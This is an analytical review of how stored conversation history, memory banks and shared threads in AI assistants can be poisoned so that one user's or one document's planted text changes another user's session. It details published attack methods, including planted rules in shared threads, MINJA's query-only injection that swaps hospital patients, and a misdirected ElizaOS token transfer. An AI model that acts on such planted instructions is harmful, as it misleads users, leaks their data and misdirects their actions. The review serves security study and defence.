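# How Stored Conversation History Can Carry Malicious Context into Other Users' AI Sessions

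## How past conversations enter later sessions

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep text from past conversations and feed parts of it into later ones. This saves people from repeating themselves and lets a workplace assistant carry a team's conventions from one colleague to the next. But anyone who can influence the stored text can also influence later conversations, including other people's. In *MURMUR*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) named the deliberate version of this cross-user poisoning. An attacker puts ordinary-looking messages into state that several users share, and later, while serving someone else, the assistant takes actions the attacker chose.

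The large language model that writes an assistant's replies retains nothing from one call to the next. For each call, the surrounding software sends it a block of text, called the context, that holds instructions, history, retrieved records and the current request. OpenAI describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the whole conversation every time. The guide adds that the assistant's earlier turns in that conversation need not have come from the model.

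OpenAI and Anthropic also offer to store conversations on their own servers. An OpenAI conversation object has a durable identifier that developers can reuse across sessions and devices. Anthropic's equivalent, still in beta, expires five minutes after its last request. Neither service gives the model its own memory. When a developer chains OpenAI responses, the model has to process every earlier turn again, so OpenAI bills those turns as input. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) draw the security conclusion that conversation history is infrastructure around the model, which people can modify.

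### Four forms of stored history

A session is one continuous interaction between a user and an assistant, with its own context. To provide continuity between sessions, developers have to decide what the software keeps, and their choice determines who can write to the history and who receives it.

The simplest choice is to carry over the full transcript. It contains the users' messages, the assistant's replies, and often material that the assistant read. OpenAI's conversation objects, for example, store tool calls and tool outputs alongside the messages. Someone who writes a web page or file that the assistant reads can therefore contribute to a transcript without taking part in the conversation. In a private chat, the transcript goes back to the user who started it. A shared thread is a single running transcript that several users write to and the assistant reads as a whole, so every participant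 is both a writer and a recipient. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, covers this case in *Thread*, explaining that malicious instructions last for the rest of the thread, which may run over many sessions and reach everyone who uses it.

When a conversation nears the limit on how much text a model can accept at once, or when a session ends, many systems have the model condense the conversation into a summary. This step is called compaction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of four channels through which assistants write long-term memory. The model judges what is important across everything in the context, and the compaction prompt typically does not require it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. Text from anyone who could write to the transcript can therefore enter the summary if it survives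 condensing, and whoever continues from the summary receives it. Condensing can also change how a claim reads. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and the stored notes sometimes expressed it with more confidence than the user had.

Extracted memories are shorter still: single preferences, facts or conventions that the software picks out of a conversation. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which the software selects salient statements, often rewrites them, discards the rest, and later looks up the stored statements by their similarity in meaning to a new request. Who can write these memories depends on the product. Claude Tag, presented in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 2026), puts one assistant in a Slack channel to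 serve everyone there. According to Anthropic's documentation, anyone in a channel can save, read and correct that channel's notes by talking to the assistant, which also saves facts on its own initiative. From a public channel, the assistant can also save workspace notes, which it reads in every channel of the workspace, including private ones. Someone outside a private channel may therefore contribute to text that the assistant reads inside it. This is a documented feature of a beta product, and the workspace's owners can inspect and delete the notes.

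The last form is the task record, an account of a completed job that the assistant can imitate. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a system that uses such records, EHRAgent, which answers questions about hospital databases by writing code. Each record holds the user's query, the assistant's reasoning and the code. The software stores the records in a memory bank and retrieves a few for each new query. The model receives the old queries and their solutions, followed by the new query, and uses them as examples. In the general design that Dong and colleagues assume, user feedback after the task helps decide whether the record is kept. Any user can therefore add a record by completing a task, and if the bank is shared, the software can retrieve that record for anyone who makes a similar request.

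A task record influences the model more than a stored fact does, because the model copies the method in the record. *SMSR* (2026) describes this as data acting as instructions. Some assistants also turn finished tasks into reusable procedures. Dash and colleagues consider these procedures a higher-impact target because they directly control execution.

### Writing, reading and answering

All four forms fit a small model from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, who developed it to study how one user's harmless instructions can spoil another user's results. The shared state $S_t$ is everything that the system holds at step $t$, whether transcripts, summaries, notes or records. A user $u_t$ sends a request $x_t$, and the assistant returns an output $y_t$ and perhaps takes actions $a_t$. A write function then updates the state:

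$$S_{t+1} = W(S_t, u_t, x_t, y_t, a_t)$$

When a user makes a request at some later step $t'$, a read function selects a view of the state, and the agent function answers from the request and that view:

$$z_{t'} = R(S_{t'}, u_{t'}, x_{t'}), \qquad (y_{t'}, a_{t'}) = f(u_{t'}, x_{t'}, z_{t'})$$

Yang and colleagues illustrate the functions with a question about "last year". One user asks it and explains that the phrase means the past twelve months, and $W$ stores the exchange. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, $R$ retrieves the earlier exchange and $f$ applies the wrong definition without mentioning it. An attack relies on the same sequence, except that the attacker chooses the stored text for its effect.

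Such an attack has four stages. The attacker gets the write step to save a planted record (write). The record stays in the state until the later user arrives (persist). The retrieval step places it in that user's context (retrieve), and the model acts on it (affect). The equations have no separate function for persistence, but $W$ runs after every interaction between the planting and the later request, and each run may merge, shorten or discard stored records. Lin and colleagues list six phases, of which the first four correspond closely to these and the last two are sharing and clean-up.

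Yang and colleagues also supply a test for the last stage. It runs the later user's request against the state before the source interaction and again against the state after it, then compares the results. An unwelcome answer counts as a successful attack only if the stored fragment caused it. Without the comparison, ordinary mistakes by the model would be counted too.

Failure at any stage stops the attack, which makes published success rates easy to misread. Lin and colleagues cite InjecMEM, an attack that plants its record in a single interaction. It succeeded in 76.6% of the cases in which the software retrieved the planted record, but in 35.6% of all cases. These figures imply that the software retrieved the record a little under half the time. Lin and colleagues also report that *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted through outside documents, measures how often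 the memories are stored separately from how often they are later used, so its rate for later use is not the rate for the whole attack.

Other papers define the process slightly differently. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), the system writes to memory once, at the end of each session, and the attacker may insert text at only one point, which must be followed by at least one more session. Its retrieval function takes the stored memory and the new request as inputs, but not the user's identity. In Yang and colleagues' version, both $W$ and $R$ receive the user's identity. A designer could use it to restrict whose text reaches whom, although the model does not require $R$ to use it.

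### Who can plant a record

An attacker who is an ordinary user of the same assistant needs the least access. Dong and colleagues assume an attacker who behaves like any other user and cannot edit the memory bank or interfere with other people's requests. The system only has to share one memory bank among its users, which Dong and colleagues consider common in existing agent designs. Wang and colleagues make the same point about shared workplace assistants, where any member of a channel, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, can send messages that the assistant may store.

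An attacker without an account can hide instructions in content that they control and the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. This technique is called indirect prompt injection. When a legitimate user asks for a summary of the document, the hidden text enters that user's context, and the write step saves some of it. Keeping each user's memory private does not prevent this, because the victim's own assistant saves the text. Dash and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who knows neither which model is in use nor what the store contains. They exclude stores that several users share, so they measure harm only to the person whose assistant read the document. Harming a colleague also requires a shared store or thread.

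The remaining attacker has access to the store or to the software that retrieves from it. Giovanny and colleagues give compromised databases and compromised middleware as examples, and their attacker has no access to the model's internals. This attacker can skip $W$ and rewrite $S$ directly, or tamper with what $R$ returns. Such access is by far the hardest to get. Dong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack, AgentPoison, for assuming direct write access when most attackers can only talk to the assistant. The objection is fair because such access is less likely, but it matters less to an organisation whose database administrators, contractors or other programs already have it.

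None of these attackers can read the later user's session or type into it, and they must choose their text before they know exactly what the later user will ask. (Someone who hijacks the later user's account can do both, and so doesn't need stored history.) Wang and colleagues consider a mixed case, in which the later user opens a document containing a phrase the attacker chose to trigger retrieval of the planted record. The attacker's words then reach the session through both the document and the record, but the attacker still has no access to the session itself.

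### The term "side channel"

Developers build stored history to carry text from one session to another, and malicious text can reach another user's session the same way. *SMSR* points out that attackers get in through the same write path that makes the assistant useful. People sometimes call stored history a side channel, but in computer security that term usually means that information leaks out of a system through an incidental effect of its operation, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. An observer can measure the effect to infer a secret. Developers usually close a side channel by removing or masking the incidental effect, which slows the system somewhat, but they could not remove this channel without removing the memory.

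In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked, in "A Note on the Confinement Problem", how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the data reaching the program's owner. He sorted the possible leaks into storage, legitimate channels (such as the bill for the service), and covert channels, which are not intended to carry information at all (such as the program's effect on the machine's load). In one of the simplest leaks, a service with its own memory could collect data during the customer's call and give it to its owner when the owner called later.

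Stored history is like the storage channels Lampson described, rather than his covert channels, because text written in one person's session is read in another's. Lampson was worried about programs leaking secrets, whereas the concern here is malicious instructions entering a session. Lampson's program might also be working for its owner against the customer, while an assistant that reads a planted record may be working exactly as its designers intended. "Cross-user poisoning" is the more exact name when the planted text comes from another user's input.

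### Injection that ends, poisoned training and stolen history

An ordinary prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the context, so the attacker has to deliver it again each time they want to affect the user. With persistent memory, as Dash and colleagues point out, one successful write is enough, and the original page or message can disappear afterwards. The same text can be an ordinary injection or a persistent one, depending on whether the software saves it. Persistence also makes attacks harder to detect, because a filter that checks one session at a time examines either the session where the text is planted, before any harm has occurred, or the session where the harm occurs, when the source is no longer there. MITRE groups both routes to lasting influence, memory and threads, under *AI Agent Context Poisoning*.

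Poisoned training data also persists, but it changes the model itself. An attacker corrupts examples before or during training, and these alter the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Dong and colleagues stress that a planted record instead leaves the parameters unchanged and works as an example that the model receives when it answers. The record can take effect as soon as the system stores it. Deleting it requires no retraining, though copies may survive in summaries and other derived text. Replacing the model does not clear the store, so the new model may receive the same record.

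The same storage and retrieval that let attackers insert malicious context also let them steal conversation history. Lin and colleagues review attacks that question an assistant until it reveals stored records, and others that test whether a particular record is in the store. They also describe systems that search a pooled store and return one user's entries to another. This harms the entry's author if the entry is confidential, and the recipient if the author planted it.

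## Planting content through ordinary use of a shared assistant

Patlan and colleagues measured how far an ordinary user can influence a colleague's session through shared threads, and Dong and colleagues measured the same for a shared memory bank. In most trials with capable models, the attacker's messages changed what the assistant did for other users. But the histories were nearly empty, and the success rate can fall sharply once legitimate records are present, at least for the memory bank.

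### A rule planted in a shared thread

Patlan and colleagues treat a shared thread as a growing list of messages. Each message has a role (user or assistant), the speaker's identity, the text and, for assistant turns, a trace of the tool calls and their results. In the notation of the previous section, $W$ only appends to the list and $R$ returns the whole list, whichever user the assistant is answering. A planted message is therefore still there in full when a colleague uses the thread, so the experiments test only whether the model acts on it.

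The attackers are ordinary users. They can send a limited number of messages, each of which gets a normal reply, and they cannot edit or delete anything in the transcript. They choose a sequence of actions $\tilde{a}$ that they want the assistant to take for someone else, such as emailing a particular address. If they finish writing at step $t_0$, the attack succeeds when there is a later step $t' > t_0$ such that

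$$u_{t'} \in U_{\text{benign}} \quad \text{and} \quad \tilde{a} \preceq a_{t'}$$

The criterion is met when the assistant is serving a benign user at that step and its actions match the attacker's sequence. Agreeing to the attacker's rule or mentioning it to a colleague doesn't count. The criterion doesn't include the comparison run that Yang and colleagues recommend, which sends the same request to a clean history. This omission matters less here because an assistant is very unlikely to send a fixed message to an unrelated address by chance.

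The requests came from two existing benchmarks for single-user agents. The Airline environment has 50 customer-service tasks, which the researchers split between two simulated travellers, so that one might know the account number and the other the booking reference. The Workspace environment has 40 tasks involving email, calendars and files, and the Slack environment has 21 involving team chat. The 14 attack goals spread over the three environments produced 495 combinations of task and attack. GPT-4.1-mini simulated the benign users. The assistants ran on GPT-4.1, two smaller versions of it, and Claude Sonnet 4.

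In the simplest test, the attacker planted one rule and the assistant then handled one task for someone else. The attack succeeded in an average of 69.4% of cases on GPT-4.1 and 84.9% on Claude Sonnet 4 across the three environments. In a longer test, five tasks ran at the same time after a single planting. The table shows the results of both tests, with the five-task counts added up across environments.

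| Model | One task | One task, with input filter | Five tasks: runs with at least one compromised | Five tasks: runs with four or more compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.4% | 43.3% | 72 of 103 | 44 of 103 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 51.0% | 30.7% | 69 of 103 | 20 of 103 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 18.8% | 6.8% | 35 of 103 | 8 of 103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.9% | 56.3% | 103 of 103 | 87 of 103 |

The attack's success rate varied widely between environments, which the averages don't show. On GPT-4.1 the attack worked in 45% of Workspace cases and about 82% of Slack cases. GPT-4.1-nano almost never followed the planted rule in Slack but did so in nearly half of the Airline cases. The appendix gives GPT-4.1's Airline rate as 81% in one place and 74% in another, so differences of a few points mean little.

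The input filter was an open classifier from the security company Protect AI that labels text as prompt injection or harmless. Patlan and colleagues removed the attacks that the classifier flagged and recalculated the rates. The filtered rates therefore apply to an attacker who sends one fixed message and gives up if it is blocked. An attacker who could reword blocked messages might do better. The researchers rejected filters that flag any instruction at all, because people in a shared thread constantly give the assistant instructions and such a filter would block much of their work. Their argument is sensible, but they did not measure how much legitimate work would be lost.

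### How long the planted rule lasted

In the five-task test, the planted rule affected at least one task in 59% of Slack runs, 61% of Workspace runs and 86% of Airline runs. (The paper's main text swaps the last two figures, but the counts in its appendix confirm the order given here.) In each environment, the rule affected at least four tasks in more than half of these runs. The attacker sent no further messages, but the planted one remained in the transcript.

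Claude Sonnet 4 accounts for much of this persistence. Without its runs, the share of compromised Workspace runs with four or more affected tasks drops from 54% to 26%. Every Workspace count in the appendix is a multiple of three, so the 48 runs per model may represent fewer than 48 independent trials.

Patlan and colleagues also report that the average number of compromised tasks rises as more tasks run together, and they suggest that the model has trouble keeping the tasks apart. But the average would rise even if the chance of compromise stayed the same for each task, because a run with five tasks has more tasks to compromise than a run with two.

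Two features of the simulation favour the attacker. The planted messages come before any benign user has written anything, whereas a real team's thread might already contain months of conversation. The simulated users also see only the messages about their own task, so none of them can notice the planted rule and object. The researchers justify this second choice by saying that people in group chats ignore messages about other matters. That is often true, but a single colleague who reads the channel could spot a strange standing instruction.

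### Why the models obeyed

The researchers compared the planted rules with indirect prompt injection by running the original attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that supplied the Workspace and Slack tasks. The hidden instructions in those attacks almost never worked. On GPT-4.1, they succeeded in 0% of Workspace cases and 1.9% of Slack cases, compared with 45% and 82% for the planted rules. On Claude Sonnet 4, they succeeded in 0% and 1.0%, compared with 77% and 98%.

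Patlan and colleagues attribute this to message roles. Developers train models to treat messages differently according to whether they come from the system (the operator's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. They also train models to be cautious about instructions inside a document or a tool result, which is supposed to be data. But a colleague's message arrives in the user role, which is meant for instructions. The model has no separate role for each person, so one user's rule has the same standing as another user's request.

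In their illustration, an attacker, Mallory, asks the assistant to add a link to all reminders. When Dana later asks to see her reminder, it contains Mallory's link. The transcripts in the experiments label messages with speakers' names, so the model could in principle tell Mallory from Dana. But the names are just text, and nothing establishes that Mallory's rule applies only to Mallory. The assistant also can't simply ignore rules from other people. If a team leader asks it to put the meeting link in everyone's reminders, it should probably comply, and that request looks much like Mallory's.

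This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out others. The hidden instructions used standard wording published in 2024, so developers had had time to train their models to resist it, though the researchers acknowledge that prompt injection in general remains unsolved. The planted rules were worded differently. Each sat inside a fixed template that partly imitates turns from other roles in the conversation, so the messages don't look very ordinary. A model might have obeyed because it mistook the text for an operator's instruction, confusing roles rather than users. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to send the same plain request through both channels, or from different speakers, but the paper reports no such test.

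Some of the other evidence suggests that the model confuses overlapping conversations. GPT-4.1's average success on ordinary tasks rose from 67% with one task to 72% with two simultaneous tasks, then fell to 62% with five, a decline the researchers attribute to this confusion. The changes are small, though, and in the Slack environment the outcome of a single task shifts the success rate by almost five points. When the researchers limited the context to messages from one task group, the attack success rate dropped to zero. That is consistent with their diagnosis, but removing the planted text would have stopped the attack whatever the model's reason for obeying it. Cases with no attacker are better support because nobody in them is imitating an operator. In Yang and colleagues' example, one user's harmless definition of "last year" spoils another user's answer.

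### Tests on Continua and ElizaOS

Patlan and colleagues also tried the attack on two existing products: Continua, an assistant for group chats, and ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency. They got past the safeguards in both. They used their own Discord server and accounts, so no outside user was at risk, and they said they were sharing the findings with the developers.

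In Continua, a reminder that the assistant created for one user contained a link that another user had planted. Once the safeguards no longer applied, a simple request like Mallory's was enough to plant it. This is the paper's best evidence that a colleague's plain instruction can carry over to another user, although it is a single demonstration.

In ElizaOS, a user asked the assistant to send tokens to one address, and it sent them to the attacker's address instead. The software reloads recent history for every request, and neither the software nor the model verifies who wrote each entry. ElizaOS also shares one memory across several platforms, so a message planted on Discord redirected a transfer that someone requested on X, where the attacker's text had never appeared. The payment software acted on the model's interpretation of the conversation without independently checking the address.

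The confirmed transfers were of 0.001 tokens on Sepolia, a test network whose tokens have no monetary value, although the paper describes the stolen funds as actual cryptocurrency. The demonstration still matters because the assistant could make real transfers in the same way. The researchers give no success rate for either product, so how often the attack would work is unknown. The ElizaOS tests date from March 2025, and both products may have changed since.

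In ElizaOS, stored history can also work against the attacker. The history keeps a record of attempts that the software blocked, which makes the assistant more likely to resist the next one.

### Getting the assistant to write the record

With a memory bank, the attacker also has to get a record stored and later retrieved. Dong and colleagues designed an attack called MINJA that does this using only queries.

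Their main example involves two hospital patients. The attacker wants the assistant to use the second patient's data whenever somebody asks about the first, so that a clinician who requests one person's prescriptions gets another's. Let $q_v$ be an ordinary question about the first patient (the "victim" in the paper's terms) and $R_t$ the reasoning that would correctly answer the same question about the second. The ideal planted record has the form

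$$(q_v,\ [b,\ R_t])$$

where $b$, the bridging step, is a statement that gives a reason for treating one patient's data as the other's. A model that receives this record as an example may copy both the bridging step and the wrong lookup when it answers the next question about the first patient.

The attacker can't write the record directly, because the assistant generates the reasoning in it. So the attacker asks a normal question about the first patient and adds an explanation of why the second patient's identifier is the right one to use. The assistant accepts the explanation, repeats it in its reasoning and looks up the wrong patient. The software then saves the exchange. The attacker asks again with less of the explanation, and this time the software retrieves the earlier record as an example, which helps the model produce the same wrong reasoning. After a few rounds the question contains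 no explanation, but the assistant still answers it from the wrong patient's data.

The last record is the most useful to the attacker. Its question looks like one a clinician would ask, so the software is likely to retrieve it when a clinician asks something similar. The gradual shortening also makes planting more reliable. In a test on three pairs, removing the shortening cut the rate of successful injection from 93.3% to 75.6%. Attack success against later users fell less, from 87.8% to 82.2%.

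The agents in the experiments did little to keep malicious records out of storage. Two of the three kept every record, without the user feedback that the general design relies on. The third kept only records of tasks that the user considered successful, but during the planting the user is the attacker.

### What MINJA achieved

The researchers tested the attack on three agents. They ran EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent, on two medical databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. RAP shops on a simulated website stocked with real Amazon products. The third agent, which the researchers built themselves, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The attacks aimed to make EHRAgent swap patients or medications, RAP buy a different product, and the question-answering agent shift the letter of its answer. Each row of the table averages results over nine pairs of victim and target terms.

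| Agent and data | Model | Injection success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, shopping | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

Dong and colleagues report that these results average 98.2% for injection and 76.8% for attack success. Injection succeeds when the assistant produces the attacker's reasoning in reply to one of the attacker's own questions. Attack success is the share of later test questions containing the victim term for which the assistant produces the same reasoning. The researchers measured attack success after the attacker had sent every question, including any that planted nothing, so it already reflects failures to store or retrieve a record.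 It is therefore the more informative measure, and it also varies much more, from 30% for one pair to 100% for several others.

The attack changed average accuracy on questions without the victim term by less than two percentage points on the medical and shopping tasks, but lowered it by ten points on MMLU. An operator who monitored only the agent's overall accuracy would probably miss a planted record about one patient.

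The planting queries are easier to recognise than their results, at least for someone who knows what to look for. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether queries were malicious. With a prompt written for the medical version of the attack, it caught 131 of 135 attack queries on MIMIC-III but none of the 135 for the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 123 of the attack queries on MIMIC-III and 53 of those for the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on MIMIC-III. At that rate, a hospital using the general prompt would have most of its legitimate questions flagged.

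### Which assistants share a memory bank

MINJA requires a memory bank that all users share, a design that gives agents more examples to draw on. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT as one case, claiming that its "Improve the model for everyone" setting lets all users share their saved memories.

OpenAI's documentation does not support that claim. *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company may use chats and saved memories to help improve its models when the setting is on. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* also describes using memories for improvement, and excludes content from Team and Enterprise customers. *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, says ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. All three concern training, and none describes placing one person's saved memories in another person's context, which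 the attack requires. A planted memory might conceivably influence a future model through training, but that would be poisoned training data, over which the attacker has much less control.

Claude Tag is a closer commercial example, since everyone in a Slack channel can read and write its notes. But those notes are facts and conventions, and nobody has shown that MINJA's success rates for task records apply to them. Where each user has a separate memory bank, Dong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could take over someone's account. That is possible, but it loses the attack's main attraction, which is that any ordinary user can carry it out.

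### The effect of legitimate records

The memory banks in the main MINJA experiments started almost empty, with four records for EHRAgent and none for the other two agents. While the attacker was planting records, simulated users sent 50 harmless queries (30 for the question-answering agent), none of which mentioned the victim term. The attacker had 15 questions for each medical or shopping pair and repeated each one in progressively shorter versions. On MIMIC-III, this could produce up to 75 planted records, compared with 54 legitimate ones, none of them about the patient in question.

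Dong and colleagues varied the number of harmless queries, using three pairs for each dataset. On MIMIC-III, attack success fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless queries to 61.1% with 50, 44.4% with 75 and 31.1% with 100. It stayed between 82% and 96% on eICU and above 96% on the shopping task. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, which makes the planted records harder to retrieve. They report that the injection success rate remained above 90% throughout, but it was 82.2% on MIMIC-III with 100 harmless queries.

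When the bank already contained records from an attack on one pair, the success rate of a second attack on another pair also fell, from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU. An attacker can't assume that no one else has planted records in the bank.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, published in January 2026, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the patient-swapping attack on a medical agent under conditions less favourable to the attacker. They used GPT-4o-mini and the smaller open model Llama-3.1-8B. They first ran the attack against an empty memory bank, where it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama, close to the 57% that Dong and colleagues found for patient swaps with GPT-4.

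Next they put six legitimate records in the bank before the attack. Four were general medical queries, and two were queries about the victim patient that differed from the test question. Attack success dropped to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to 0% on Llama. Increasing the attacker's queries from two to four made no significant difference. Retrieving ten records per request instead of three partly restored the attack's success, raising it from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27.27% on Llama.

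A bank of only six records had a surprisingly large effect, but the experiment was also small. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients and one test question, with 50 variants of the attacker's added explanation. Their attacker sent two queries in the main comparison, while the MINJA attacker had 15 and repeated each one. Their system also retrieved records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, while MINJA's agents compared texts by meaning. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between the two studies' results.

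The injection rates that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues report are hard to compare across models. With legitimate records in the memory bank, the rate fell to 26.67% on GPT-4o-mini but stayed at 99.95% on Llama. They attribute the GPT-4o-mini figure to the software retrieving the malicious text less often. For Llama, they say the system accepted the text into memory but the model seldom acted on it. If so, the two figures describe different stages of the attack. The attack success rates are safer to compare, since both count answers about the wrong patient.

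The attack's success seems to depend more on how many legitimate records the bank holds about the victim than on the bank's total size. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their own test does not establish this, and the MINJA results for eICU and shopping are evidence against any rule based on size alone. A patient with a long history may be well protected, but a patient admitted yesterday has few legitimate records however many the hospital holds in total. No experiment has yet tested a large bank with many legitimate records on the attacker's chosen subject, so for now 76.8% is best read as the success rate in a young bank where only the attacker has written about that subject.

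### Newer models

These experiments used old models. Most of the MINJA results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the newest models in the shared-thread tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, were released in the first half of 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either attack on a model released in 2026.

Better models are not necessarily more resistant to these attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 followed planted rules far more often than smaller models did, perhaps because they are better at carrying instructions across a long conversation. In the shopping task, MINJA worked more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4. Dong and colleagues also ran the question-answering attack on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They tried Llama-2-7B too, but it scored below random guessing on the ordinary questions they checked, so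 an attack result for it would have meant little.

Tests of 2026 models against other kinds of memory poisoning have had mixed results. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports ten trials for each model and goal. When the planted text promoted a particular card, GPT-5.5 recommended it in 100% of trials, the older GPT-5.2 in 40%, Claude Haiku in 10%, and Claude Opus in 0%. When the goal was to steal credentials, GPT-5.2 and Haiku were the more vulnerable models. A company that chose its model based on one of these tests could easily do badly on the other.

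In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), an attack on personal assistants using Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded from start to finish in 71.4% of cases when the assistant was working in the background and 48.2% when it was working in the foreground. *MemoryDojo*, which includes GPT-5.6-Luna among its models, places the malicious text in the result of a tool call and finds that all five memory systems it covers are susceptible, to widely varying degrees. These studies show that some recent models still act on poisoned memories, but they don't measure how often one user's messages would change another user's session.

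*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) comes closest to such a measurement, because one model writes to a store and a different model reads from it. With GPT-5.1 writing and GPT-4o reading, the reader leaked data in half of 80 trials. The researchers warn against counting this as a transfer through memory. Because of a software fault, the store held only the planted rule's name, and the malicious document was still in a collection that the reader could search. They think the reader most likely found the instructions there.

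## Planting content through documents the assistant reads

Giving every user a private memory blocks the attacks in the previous section, but not indirect prompt injection. Suppose a supplier sends a report and a manager asks the assistant to summarise it. The report contains a hidden instruction to remember that the manager prefers the supplier's products, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the manager. Weeks later the manager asks for a comparison of suppliers, and the false preference affects the answer.

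*Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, follows this route from the document to the later session. Its attacker controls part of one document and can't see the model, the store, the retrieval step or the later conversation. The attack succeeds only if three conditions all hold:

1. The write step saves a memory with the meaning the attacker intended.
2. The retrieval step places that memory in the context of a new session.
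3. The model then behaves as the attacker wanted.

These match the write, retrieve and affect stages described earlier. The experiments don't test persistence, because they included no sessions between storing the record and retrieving it, when the software might have merged or discarded it. The researchers also did not systematically study users correcting or deleting their memories.

### Getting the false memory written

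The researchers tested two designs for the write step. In one, the model that reads the document also decides what to save, using a memory tool. In the other, a separate model called a memory manager reviews the exchange afterwards and extracts facts from it. The manager sees only the user's question and the assistant's answer, never the document, so the attack works only if the assistant repeats the false fact in its answer.

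The test set had 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory to plant through it. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails, computer code and company filings. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the assistant's behaviour in conversation, such as a brand preference, a political belief or an invented illness. In the other 200, it concerned actions, such as sending data to an outsider or sabotaging work.

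The attack used the same template for every pair and changed only the memory. An older Kimi model, K2.5, proposed and criticised wordings, and a small open model was the practice target. The researchers chose the final version based on its success on two older Claude models. The table shows how often that version planted the intended memory.

| Model | Behaviour, model writes | Behaviour, manager writes | Action, model writes | Action, manager writes |
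|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Patlan and colleagues found that hidden instructions from a 2024 benchmark almost never worked on GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. The newer models tested here obeyed hidden instructions most of the time when a new template disguised them as a note from the user. An older attack, disguised as a product review, succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that wording was a major reason the earlier attacks failed.

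The models were following explicit instructions in the document, not saving every fact it gave about the user. In a smaller test of 30 cases per wording, GPT-5.4 saved the memory 97.5% of the time when the text explicitly asked it to, but less than 10% of the time when the text only mentioned or hinted at the fact.

Legitimate records offered little protection at this stage, unlike in the MINJA experiments. Half of the test cases started with harmless memories in the store, but this barely changed how often most models saved the false memory.

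A separate manager lowered the rate for every model, but the size of the drop depends heavily on which model acts as manager. When the researchers replayed the same conversations through five small models in that role, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The main results use Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a more cautious manager would probably have lowered the rate further than the table shows.

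### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted more often

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recognised the attack and told the user about it. In the behaviour tests with its own memory tool, it explicitly refused in 41.9% of the cases where it saved nothing. When the other models saved nothing, they nearly always ignored the instruction silently, so their users would not have learned that the document contained one. When Claude did comply, it typically began its reply by announcing that it had saved a memory, so an attentive user could catch it.

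Part of the difference comes from the software around the model, because each company has its own system prompt, memory tool and way of presenting documents. The researchers reconstructed these setups, partly from leaked prompts, and swapped them between models on 100 of the pairs. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97% of cases with the GPT-style setup, 3% with the Claude-style setup and 1% with the Gemini-style one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 36% of cases with its own setup and 77% with the GPT-style one.

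The GPT-style setup inserts a document as plain text with no visible boundary, while the Claude-style setup wraps it in labelled tags and warns the model that stored memories may be malicious. The researchers swapped the whole setup at once, so the test can't show which element mattered, but it does show that GPT-5.5's 99.8% result depends on the setup. Some of Claude's resistance came from the model itself, since even with the GPT-style setup it saved only 56% of the action memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5.

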